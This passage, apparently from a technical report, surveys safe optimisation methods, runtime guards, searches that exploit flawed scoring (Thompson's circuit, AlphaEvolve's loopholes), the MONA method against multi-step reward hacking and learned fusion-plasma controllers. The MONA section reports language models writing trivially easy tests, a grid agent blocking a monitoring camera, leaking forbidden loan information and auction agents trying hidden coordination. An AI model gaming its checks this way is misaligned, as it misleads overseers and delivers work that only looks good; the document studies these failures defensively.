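SafeOpt's lower bounds are reliable only if performance is no more irregular than the method assumes. The proofs measure irregularity with the RKHS norm, which is larger for more irregular functions. The user must supply an upper limit on this norm before the first trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the proper calculation with a rule of thumb, typically two to four standard deviations around the prediction. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a computer-generated function to see what difference this made.

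| How the researchers set the confidence bounds | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| Proper formula, norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Proper formula, correct norm | 0 |

The proper formula was supposed to keep unsafe runs below 1 percent. It did so with the correct norm, but when the norm was too low, the rate was about 13 times that limit. The simulation shows that the guarantee can fail badly without any bug in the algorithm, but it tested only one artificial function, so it doesn't show how often real projects go wrong.

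Setting the norm very high makes the bounds so wide that the search may get stuck at its starting point. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary of this work for control engineers, that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety guarantee for an algorithm that does so. But measurements from the safe region cannot by themselves rule out a sudden change just outside it, so any such proof must still assume something about how performance varies beyond that region.

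Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, relies only on the limit L and a known maximum measurement error. If both are right, every trial is guaranteed to be safe, even if the statistical model is wrong. Engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, and they have more experience with L than with the norm. They cannot safely find L by experiment, because the experiments would need to be safe too. LoSBO is also no better than SafeOpt at crossing a gap.

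For some machines no useful value of L exists. *SCOPE* (Kim, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2022) reports that a computer's power use can change dramatically from one second to the next. On real servers, the researchers collected hardware settings that kept one data-processing program under its power limit throughout a run. A second program using the same settings exceeded its limit 32 times, though it could stay under its limit throughout with settings chosen for it. Even the first program exceeded the limit 20 times when it processed different data of the same size.

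The SCOPE system keeps measuring and moves only to settings close to the last one that proved safe. It broke the power limit about one-twelfth as often as StageOPT, a successor to SafeOpt, and ran programs slightly faster. The case for SCOPE rests on these results. It still breaks the limit occasionally, which is tolerable for a server because a server can survive a brief overload.

### Actions with no record

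Online services face a similar problem when they add new items. SafeOpt can estimate the value of an untried setting from its neighbors, but the recommender in the film experiment had no records of the new films. Kiyohara and colleagues traced both failures in that experiment to wrong estimates of value. Standard training overestimated poor films, which made the new system unsafe when the old one was already good. The safer method underestimated the new films and so recommended them too rarely.

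In a second experiment, a system had to pick a suitable label for each document in a Wikipedia collection. The old system could use 8,000 of the 10,000 labels, and the other 2,000 were new. A run counted as unsafe if the new system fell below the required level of performance.

| Method | Unsafe runs out of 30, poor old system | New labels chosen | Unsafe runs out of 30, good old system | New labels chosen |
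|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30 | 16.7% | 30 | 13.1% |
| Training with cautious value estimates | 30 | 28.4% | 30 | 30.1% |
| Old system, with random new labels 5% of the time | 0 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| Safe method, one deployment | 0 | 9.1% | 0 | 1.1% |
| Safe method, five deployments | 0 | 10.8% | 2 | 2.4% |

The method with cautious value estimates failed every time and chose the most new labels, so it is necessary to check how a method treats new actions even when it has a reputation for caution. Spreading the safe method over five deployments led it to choose more new labels. When the old system was good, however, new labels remained rare and two of the 30 runs were unsafe.

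When the old system was good, the crude method of choosing a random new label 5 percent of the time tried more new labels than the safe method and never broke the limit. Even if every new label had been worthless, performance would have fallen by only 5 percent. This works because a bad label affects only one document. The five-deployment method likewise only requires average performance over all deployments so far to stay above the limit, so a good deployment can offset a bad one. Neither method would suit a chemical reactor, where one bad action can destroy the plant.

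### Runtime guards

A runtime guard lets a controller propose any command, however unusual, and intervenes only when the command could lead to danger. The classic example is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor must switch while the fallback can still bring the system to safety, well before anything has gone wrong.

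Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 100, and the level can rise by at most 5 per second. The fallback closes the inlet valve, which takes 3 seconds, so the level may rise by another 15 after the switch. If the monitor checks once a second, it may detect the danger a second late, which adds 5 more, so it must switch to the fallback at 80. Below that level, the unverified controller can give any command without making the tank overflow. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller was trained or whether anyone understands it.

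The guarantee depends on accurate figures for the tank. If the valve has worn and now takes 5 seconds to close, the level can reach about 110 and the guard will fail. A faulty level sensor would be just as bad. The guard also reduces performance somewhat, because a good controller might have run the tank safely at 95. A faster valve or more frequent checks would reduce this loss.

Other guards work on single commands. A shield uses a model of the system to identify in advance, for each state, the commands that could make failure unavoidable, and blocks them. Projection replaces a forbidden command with the nearest one in a precomputed set of permitted commands. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that sits between a learning controller and the machine and checks each proposed command with a statistical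 model of how the machine responds. The paper relates the accuracy of that model to the probability of staying safe.

Guards allow more novelty than quantilizers because they don't block actions for being rare. They also allow more than SafeOpt in one respect, since a controller can jump to a completely new strategy if every command along the way stays within the safe envelope. But the envelope covers only the dangers its designers included. A guard that checked only plasma stability would have let the tokamak controller keep straining the coils.

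The fallback must also be strong enough to bring the system back within its limit. Kim and colleagues compared SCOPE on their servers with RAPL, the power limiter built into Intel processors. RAPL broke the power limit 54 times as often because it could not reduce power as far as SCOPE could. Programs also took up to 9.5 times as long under RAPL, which does not optimize for speed.

For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to work out the permitted commands by hand, so some researchers train the safety filter as well as the controller. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that learns a boundary between safe and unsafe commands and alters any proposed command on the unsafe side. It learns this boundary from runs simulated with a learned model of the machine. The method is meant to keep the machine safe even where the model is uncertain, but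 it could fail where the model is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low. If the controller has learned from the same model, such an error could lead the controller to propose an unsafe command and the filter to allow it.

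## Laboratory experiments: searches that exploit their tests, and two remedies

Even methods with guarantees depend on assumptions that people can get wrong. Laboratory experiments can show what a search does when people set it up incorrectly. Researchers run the search against a flawed test and compare its results with an answer they can check, without putting a plant or a patient at risk. Some of these experiments also try remedies. One limits an AI system to plans that its overseers can follow. Another teaches people what the system has learned, so that they can follow more of its plans.

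### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an early case of a search designing a circuit directly on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose internal connections software can rewrite. The search was a genetic algorithm, which copies, mixes and mutates its best candidates to produce the next batch. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's logic cells, but no clock or off-chip components. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

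In each generation, a computer loaded 50 candidate configurations onto the chip, played ten half-second tones to each and measured the output voltage. A candidate scored well if its average output differed a lot between the two frequencies. At first the measurement varied slightly with frequency, so a configuration that merely connected the input to the output earned a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson recalibrated the score to give them zero. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

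Thompson then froze cells at fixed values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit used only 32. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers meant its cells to act as on-off logic, and digital circuit designers rely on that. The score measured only the output voltage, so the search could also use any other physical behavior of the silicon.

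This made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings, though less than one might expect. The chip's temperature had varied by about 10 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output flickered to the wrong voltage a small fraction of the time. The circuit also gave steady outputs for many frequencies that the test did not include.

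Thompson suspected that the configuration might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are identical. Thompson does not report a trial on a second chip, but moving the best configuration to a different region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 percent. Another configuration from the final batch came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

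The circuit's high score was therefore correct for the test conditions but gave little information about any others. Thompson proposed widening the test by scoring every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. He thought this would probably produce sturdier circuits but was not certain, because no test could include every combination of conditions.

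Many people who run such searches have similar stories. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects accounts of evolving programs and simulated organisms that subverted their creators' intentions or exposed bugs nobody knew about. According to the paper, few of these accounts had been published because researchers fix the bug, refocus the experiment and move on. The accounts establish that searches exploit flaws in their tests, but not how often, because nobody collects accounts of the searches that ran without incident.

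### Loose checks in mathematics

Mathematics should be a safer field for powerful searches, since a computer can often check a mathematical object completely. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses language models to rewrite programs of up to hundreds of lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve mostly wrote search programs, each of which had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.

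AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved several. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. But the researchers also observed what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions.

The first problem they tried had such a loophole. The goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to its total size, for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had proved that this score cannot exceed 0.411. The researchers calculated the overlap by numerical integration, which estimates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for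 which the integration was so inaccurate that the score came out impossibly high. The researchers wrote that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with steps of fixed width. A computer can add up the area under a step function without estimating its values between points.

Another loophole came from the way the researchers filled in missing values. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and a graph with enough links must contain triangles. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles for every share of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, and each gave one point on a chart of triangles against links. The researchers joined neighboring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, where smaller was better. The exact answer was already known, so the researchers noticed when AlphaEvolve's area came out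 smaller than the true minimum.

The true curve consists of arcs that bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on it can pass underneath. A large graph with half of all possible links can have no triangles. With two-thirds of the links, at least 22.2 percent of all triples of nodes form triangles. Halfway between, at 58.3 percent of the links, the straight line gives 11.1 percent, but the true minimum is 11.9 percent. AlphaEvolve placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the area under the arcs as possible.

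The researchers fixed this by scoring candidates only on the upper bounds their graphs could prove. As the share of links rises, the minimum share of triangles never falls, and it rises at most three times as fast as the share of links. In the example, the graph with two-thirds of the links proves that the minimum at 58.3 percent is no higher than 22.2 percent. The other graph proves only that it is no higher than 3 × 8.3 = 25 percent. The new score would use 22.2 percent, which is much too high, but an overestimate can only hurt the candidate's score. AlphaEvolve could no longer benefit from gaps between its graphs, and its results approached the correct curve.

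Worst-case scores have an advantage over the shrinkage formula because they don't require an estimate of the typical error. Here the researchers needed only a proven limit on how much the answer could differ between two graphs. SafeOpt relies on the same kind of limit, though an engineer may have to assume it rather than prove it.

### What exact checks cost

Rounding also causes trouble, because computers normally store only a limited number of digits. For one problem in Fourier analysis, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker that used rounded arithmetic, which they called leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they had to use exact fractions and extra digits. In a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, a search could have exploited rounding errors by making the cylinders nearly parallel, so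 the researchers required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.

Exact checks can also rule out good answers. One problem is to find how many times a set of points can lie on a set of lines. Rounded arithmetic can't distinguish a point exactly on a line from one very close to it, so the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts were fractions. Some arrangements do not fit on such a grid, so the search could never find them.

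Measuring a solution more strictly may lower its score only slightly. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. The researchers estimated that AlphaEvolve's best object had a volume of 1.84. They could guarantee 1.81 by counting only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout, which was still more than the volume of about 1.77 for the better of two earlier proposals.

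Using a rough check during the search and a strict one at the end takes less computation. The researchers did roughly this for a problem about polynomials, scoring candidates on a coarse grid of points and then checking the finished ones on a finer grid. This should work well when the rough check makes small, scattered errors. But if the rough check has a real loophole, the search may spend all its time exploiting it, and no one will find out until the strict check at the end that it produced nothing useful. The rough check for the overlap problem had such a loophole, so that problem needed a better evaluator during the search.

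A strict check can also be a poor guide for a search. Thompson's early attempts failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, because slightly better circuits scored no higher. For the touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on distances worked better than one that counted how many cylinders touched. With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve reduced the error to around 10⁻²³ within two hours. An error that small does not prove that an exact arrangement exists, but mathematicians have techniques for getting from such an approximation to a proof.

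Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check now serve as tests of AI systems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark in which deterministic programs check the answers. AlphaEvolve's evaluators were also deterministic. A deterministic checker always scores a given answer the same way, which makes results comparable, but the score can be consistently wrong.

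### Correct scores that do not extend

Even a check with no loopholes shows only that a solution works on the cases tested. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. An easy method uses 4,048 tiles, and the best uses 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that worked on a grid of any size, but they scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 2025 = 45². AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those sizes, but one of its programs only sometimes found the best tiling for other sizes.

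A proof can cover all cases at once. For one problem about sets of points in finite spaces, AlphaEvolve found a promising three-dimensional construction. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a formula for its size along with a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases. A third system, AlphaProof, then turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the sizes, so the researchers checked the argument by hand.

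AlphaEvolve also produced a surprising result that turned out to be correct. The researchers had compiled what they believed was a complete list of the pairs of constants that make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that violated the inequality for every other pair, but for some pairs it found none. When the researchers looked at its best polynomials, they realized that they had overlooked the problem's condition that the roots add up to zero. Part of their argument needed roots that were all real and equally far from zero, and an odd number of such roots can't add up to zero unless they are all zero. Another mathematician later proved the new inequalities.

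The surprising result in the triangle problem contradicted a theorem, so the scoring had to be wrong, whereas the one in the polynomial problem contradicted only the researchers' mistaken belief. An engineer who sees an implausibly good score from a simulator usually has no theorem to check it against. It helps to examine the candidate, as the researchers did here, and find out which feature earns the extra points.

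### MONA: approving each step in advance

People can only inspect a candidate in this way if they understand what they are looking at. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases where they might not. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method changes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn more reward. At each step, the system learns to choose the action that makes the following sum as large as possible:

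ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but it gets no credit for a step whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. The method targets multi-step reward hacks, which require at least two steps to get the undeserved reward.

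In the main experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems by first writing ten tests to specify what the program should do, then writing the program. A second language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem thoroughly. The program's reward depended on how many of these tests it passed. The model could therefore cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy to pass.

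Some made-up scores show why ordinary training encourages this. The rating of the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the model can write either thorough tests or easy ones, and both would get a perfect rating. If its program passes six out of ten thorough tests, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If its program passes all ten easy tests, the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training credits the first step, writing the tests, with the whole total, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, which removes the advantage of easy tests. It doesn't reward thorough tests either, because the rating doesn't measure thoroughness.

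The researchers trained the model ten times with each method and judged the finished programs with separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards but worse programs than MONA, even though both methods used exactly the same ratings. For instance, models trained the ordinary way learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made it trivial to write a program that passed. Both kinds of model tried this cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

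In a second task, set in a simple simulated grid, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole monitored by a camera. Each block that went in earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a block going in. By first pushing a block in front of the camera, the agent could get both blocks into the hole. If the intended plan took 10 steps and this hack took 25, the intended plan would earn 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the hack 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, which considered only its next step and the approval for that step, pushed in a single block as intended.

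The grid was small enough for the researchers to vary the planning distance and the quality of the approval. Agents that looked further ahead generally performed better, but they were also more likely to hack. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, it could still do well without hacking at some planning distance. In a third task, involving loan applications, ordinary training taught a language model to pass along information it was supposed to leave out, but MONA did not.

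### Where MONA fails and what it gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A system can also earn approval by misleading the overseer about a single action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect. They also acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that none will occur. A system might find one by accident or have learned the tendency from other training.

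The overseer must also predict how useful an action will be instead of waiting to see how it turns out. In one experiment, researchers based approval on the results a frozen model got when it finished the task, and the hacking came back because the model in training learned to steer the frozen one. This is a problem for engineers, who normally approve an unfamiliar design because it did well in a simulation. According to Farquhar and colleagues, approval based on simulated results loses most of MONA's benefit. However, it gives the system no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks, whereas Thompson's search ran on a real chip and could exploit such features.

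The authors concede that a Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, and a result in the paper's appendix helps show how severe this restriction is. Suppose the approval equals the reward that a human expert could expect to earn from the situation an action leads to. MONA then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over right afterwards, and the trained system does at least as well as one that perfectly imitates the expert. In Go, it could beat the expert, but it would choose a Move 37 only if the expert could make good use of the stone later.

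For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying closer monitoring before MONA, since developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also warned that using a monitor's verdict as part of the reward can teach a system to evade the monitor. They expected the balance between monitoring and MONA to shift as systems became more capable and their goals became vaguer. The advice therefore depends on how much harm a system could do and how well people can monitor it.

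The experiments show that ordinary training can produce multi-step hacks and that MONA can prevent them when everything else stays the same. They don't measure how often such hacks occur in practice or how much MONA would reduce performance in a chemical plant. The researchers built the tasks to include a multi-step hack that they could recognize. In the programming task, they even told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it much. They believe this subtly affected what the model learned.

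An appendix describes a further task, in which two agents competed in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, such as hiding their spending limit in the size of an opening bid, but they always went back to bidding normally, as they did under MONA. The researchers blamed the training set-up and left the task out of the main results. It is reasonable to test a remedy on tasks where the problem occurs, but a reader who saw only the three tasks in the main results might think that ordinary training goes wrong more reliably than it does.

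### Teaching people what the machine has learned

MONA limits a system to what its overseers understand, so it would give up less if they understood more. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to widen people's understanding of chess. AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo, had mastered the game solely by playing against itself. The researchers developed a method to extract new chess concepts from the program and looked for positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters then studied the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

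If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The result is suggestive, but four players are too few to show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They were also among the best players in the world, and a plant operator may find it harder to learn from a controller. Shin and colleagues analyzed the records of far more professional Go players, but those players changed their training in many ways at once, whereas the chess study tested specific concepts that the researchers had taken from the machine.

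Georgiev and colleagues describe people learning from a machine's results without any special method for extracting concepts. In one problem, AlphaEvolve built small sets of points from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyze even with Deep Think. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and got a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. In another problem, they noticed that AlphaEvolve's solutions resembled bell curves. This led them to a theorem covering infinitely many cases, although AlphaEvolve had worked on only a few hundred.

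Understanding a result can also lower people's opinion of it. The goal of one problem is to find a set of numbers that gives few different sums and few different products when its members are added or multiplied in pairs, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. With primes of around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the best known general construction. Every calculation was correct, and the scores alone would have suggested a breakthrough. Deep Think and the researchers then worked out how the program built its sets. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would become negligible as the primes grew, which more tests at the same size would not have revealed.

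Better understanding would also make MONA less restrictive. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval perfectly reflected the long-term value of every action, MONA would find the best possible strategy. A Go teacher who has studied Move 37 can approve a similar move when a program proposes one, and an engineer who has learned why an odd-looking control policy works can approve similar policies.

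People who study an AI system's concepts may learn its mistakes. Chess has an exact definition of winning, so AlphaZero's results give players good reason to trust its concepts. But a controller trained in a faulty simulator may have learned concepts that rely on the fault. An engineer who studied those concepts could mistake the controller's errors for insights and approve them more readily than someone who had never studied it.

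## Hardware trials: learned controllers for fusion plasma

Running a controller on real equipment can reveal behavior it learned from errors in its simulator, but a failed trial may damage the equipment. Fusion researchers have run such trials since 2022, on machines that can usually withstand a failed experiment.

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, inside a ring-shaped vessel. The plasma can be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius, too hot for any material to contain. One set of coils produces the main field around the ring, and another shapes the plasma, keeps it in position and helps drive a current through it. A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat well but tends to drift up or down, and an uncorrected drift can multiply in size within about a millisecond. Controllers therefore have to adjust the second set of coils constantly.

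Losing control of the plasma causes a disruption, in which the plasma collapses and releases its energy into the machine. Wang, So and colleagues (2024) write in *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs* that the load on the structure and the danger from runaway electrons grow with the plasma current. An unmitigated disruption in a power plant such as the planned ARC could stop operations for months or longer. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) warn in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage the inner wall of ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France.

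### The 2022 experiment at TCV

TCV is a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center, with a vessel 1.5 meters high. Its engineers normally combine several controllers, each for one quantity such as vertical position or plasma current, and redesigning them for a new plasma shape takes considerable effort. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with one neural network that commanded all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The network strained the coils in a way the physicists did not want to see again. The researchers made several decisions that limited what could go wrong.

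The researchers did all the trial and error in a simulator. Thousands of copies ran in parallel, usually for one to three days, and the network earned points for keeping the plasma close to its target shape, position and current. They did not adjust the network after moving it to the real machine, TCV, so the early stages of learning never took place there.

DeepMind researcher Jonas Buchli admitted in *DeepMind A.I. helps control nuclear fusion reaction, potentially producing more energy* (Kahn, 2022) that the team had worried the simulation might not be good enough. Nobody can directly measure some of the properties it needs, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. The researchers therefore chose random values for these properties in each simulated run, within ranges seen in past experiments. They hid the values from the network, so it had to find a strategy that worked across the whole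 range. They also added sensor noise, delays and errors in the power supplies. Random values can make up for uncertain numbers in the simulator's equations, but not for effects the equations leave out.

The team also knew that the simulator represented the plasma badly under some conditions. A search that could enter those conditions might earn a high score from the simulator's errors, as AlphaEvolve did from inaccurate integration. Degrave and colleagues used penalties to keep the network out, and ended a simulated run if it went in anyway. They call this learned-region avoidance. Unlike a quantilizer, it restricts the search only where the evaluator is known to be weak, so the search can still do unusual things elsewhere. However, it requires someone to know about the weakness.

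The same technique helped with a hardware fault. The power supply could get stuck at zero if the controller set the voltage too low when the current in a coil changed direction. The researchers marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the network learned to raise the voltage when reversing a current.

Simulated runs also ended, with a large penalty, when the network broke an operating limit such as the maximum current in a coil. This trained the network to stay within the limits but did not physically prevent it from crossing them. The limits evidently did not cover the mechanical strain that the physicists later objected to.

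On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma at the start of each pulse (a single run of the plasma) and held it steady until a set time, 0.0872 seconds in the first test, when the network took over. The simulated training runs had started from the plasma's state at the same moment in an earlier experiment, so the network began with a plasma much like those it had trained on.

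### Tracking errors and droplets

For the first test, the researchers thought it reasonable to aim for errors of no more than 5 kiloamperes (kA) in the plasma's current and 2 centimeters in its shape. The network met both targets in that test and in four more demanding ones.

| Plasma | Typical error in current (kA) | Typical error in shape (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 | 0.75 |
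| Very tall plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake" | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The smallest shape errors are smaller than the measurement accuracy of about 1 centimeter. The snowflake is also less precise than its row suggests. It has two X-points, where magnetic boundaries cross, and these spread the exhaust over more of the wall. The network had to reduce the distance between them from 34 centimeters to 6.6, and its typical error in tracking their positions was 3.7 centimeters.

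In the most unusual test, the network kept two separate plasmas, called droplets, in the vessel at once. The researchers rewarded it for holding each droplet in place while the currents rose, and let it choose the droplets' shapes. It succeeded for the whole 200 milliseconds of the test. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have stabilized droplets too, but only after a lot of design work. The test is therefore stronger evidence that learning reduces the design work needed to try unusual plasmas than that it can control plasmas engineers couldn't.

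When the researchers asked only for a certain position and current, the network made the plasma less tall, which removed the vertical instability. An engineer can see why this works, so it is a good example of an unrequested strategy that needs little further testing.

### Was the confidence earned?

Some of the plasma shapes came very close to the limits of the system, where the plasma might collapse and cause damage. Ambrogio Fasoli, a physicist at the Swiss Plasma Center, said the team would not have risked this without the confidence the AI gave them. He told Kahn that with the new method "we can take risks we would not dare take otherwise".

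The experiment gave good reason to believe that a network trained only in simulation could control several kinds of plasma on the real machine, but much less reason to believe that it would rarely fail. The published demonstration of each shape is essentially one pulse, apart from a repeat without heating that gave similar results. Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock (a runtime guard).

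So the confidence was justified for a trial on TCV, but largely because a failure there would probably have done limited harm. Operators can also cancel out the benefit of a better controller by moving closer to the limits, as Fasoli described, since each pulse may then be as risky as before. That can be sensible in research, where the point is to learn about new plasmas. The US Department of Energy's *AI Tackles Disruptive Tearing Instability in Fusion Plasma* (2025) similarly credits a later controller with letting scientists try scenarios they had considered too risky.

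### Avoiding tears at DIII-D

That later controller ran on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Seo and colleagues wanted to prevent tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, often causing a disruption. Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to use during a pulse, so the researchers trained a model on past experiments to predict the risk 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used the model to train a controller with this reward:

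reward = P if T < k, and k − T otherwise

P is the predicted plasma pressure on a standard scale, T is the predicted risk of tearing, from 0 to 1, and k is the highest risk the designers will accept. With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2.0 at a risk of 0.4 gives a reward of 2.0, while a pressure of 2.3 at a risk of 0.7 gives −0.2. The controller could change the heating power and the plasma's shape.

Under ordinary control, one plasma developed a tearing instability after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. With k set to 0.5 or 0.7, the learned controller kept the plasma going to the planned end of the main phase. With k = 0.2, the most cautious setting, the plasma disrupted. The model had predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to cut the heating. This might have saved the plasma, but the power was already at a minimum that the operators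 had set to keep the plasma from dropping out of its high-performance state. The controller had not been trained with such a limit. Engineers who add a safeguard to a learned controller should train and test the two together.

A second pulse under learned control disrupted after an unrelated loss of plasma current. Nearly all of the session's earlier pulses had also disrupted, but they are a poor comparison group because in some of them tearing began before the learned controller took over. Seo and colleagues also tried the controller on 1,000 states from past experiments, and it lowered the predicted risk in 98.6 percent of the unstable ones. Those predictions came from the learned model used to train the controller, so they show mainly that the training worked. The pulses that ran to the end are better evidence, because the real plasma's behavior did not depend on whether the model was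 right. The researchers described the work as a proof of concept.

### Plans that people can check first

A learned controller chooses its commands during the pulse, so nobody can review them beforehand. Wang, So and colleagues proposed using learning before the pulse instead, to write trajectories, which are complete, fixed schedules of commands. Their work was for SPARC, a tokamak that the US company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, and covered the ramp-down, when operators reduce the plasma current to end a pulse.

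The researchers trained a fast model on 336 ramp-downs from an existing simulator, then used that model to train a controller. The controller takes the operating limits as an input, so users can change a limit without retraining. Running it in simulations with different physical assumptions produces a library of trajectories, one for each set of assumptions. People can inspect each trajectory, test it in a more accurate simulator, and reject it or load it into the machine. If new evidence shows that a limit was too loose, the controller can produce new trajectories within seconds.

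This arrangement lets a search propose unusual plans without giving it control of the machine. It still requires a good simulator, because the reviewers depend on one too. A fixed trajectory also can't respond to surprises. The researchers used a different search method to write a single trajectory meant to succeed under many physical assumptions. In the existing simulator, that trajectory significantly exceeded one limit near the end, while the learned controller, which could react to the plasma, largely stayed within it. Operators have to weigh that advantage against the risk of letting a learned controller run an expensive machine.

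All of that work was in simulation. Wang, Pau and colleagues then tried learned trajectories on real plasmas in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025). Their model combined physics equations with neural networks and learned from 311 past pulses. Only five were in the high-performance range that matters for a reactor, and none of those had a complete ramp-down. To keep the networks from straying far on so little data, the researchers allowed them at most a 25 percent change to the standard formulas for how long the plasma holds its energy and particles.

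The experiment began with two ramp-downs on the old schedule, both of which disrupted at about 80 kA. The first learned trajectory reached the 40 kA target before disrupting, but an old software fault had caused poor control of the plasma's shape. The fault took two more pulses to fix. The next pulse also disrupted. The planned path was stable, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast.

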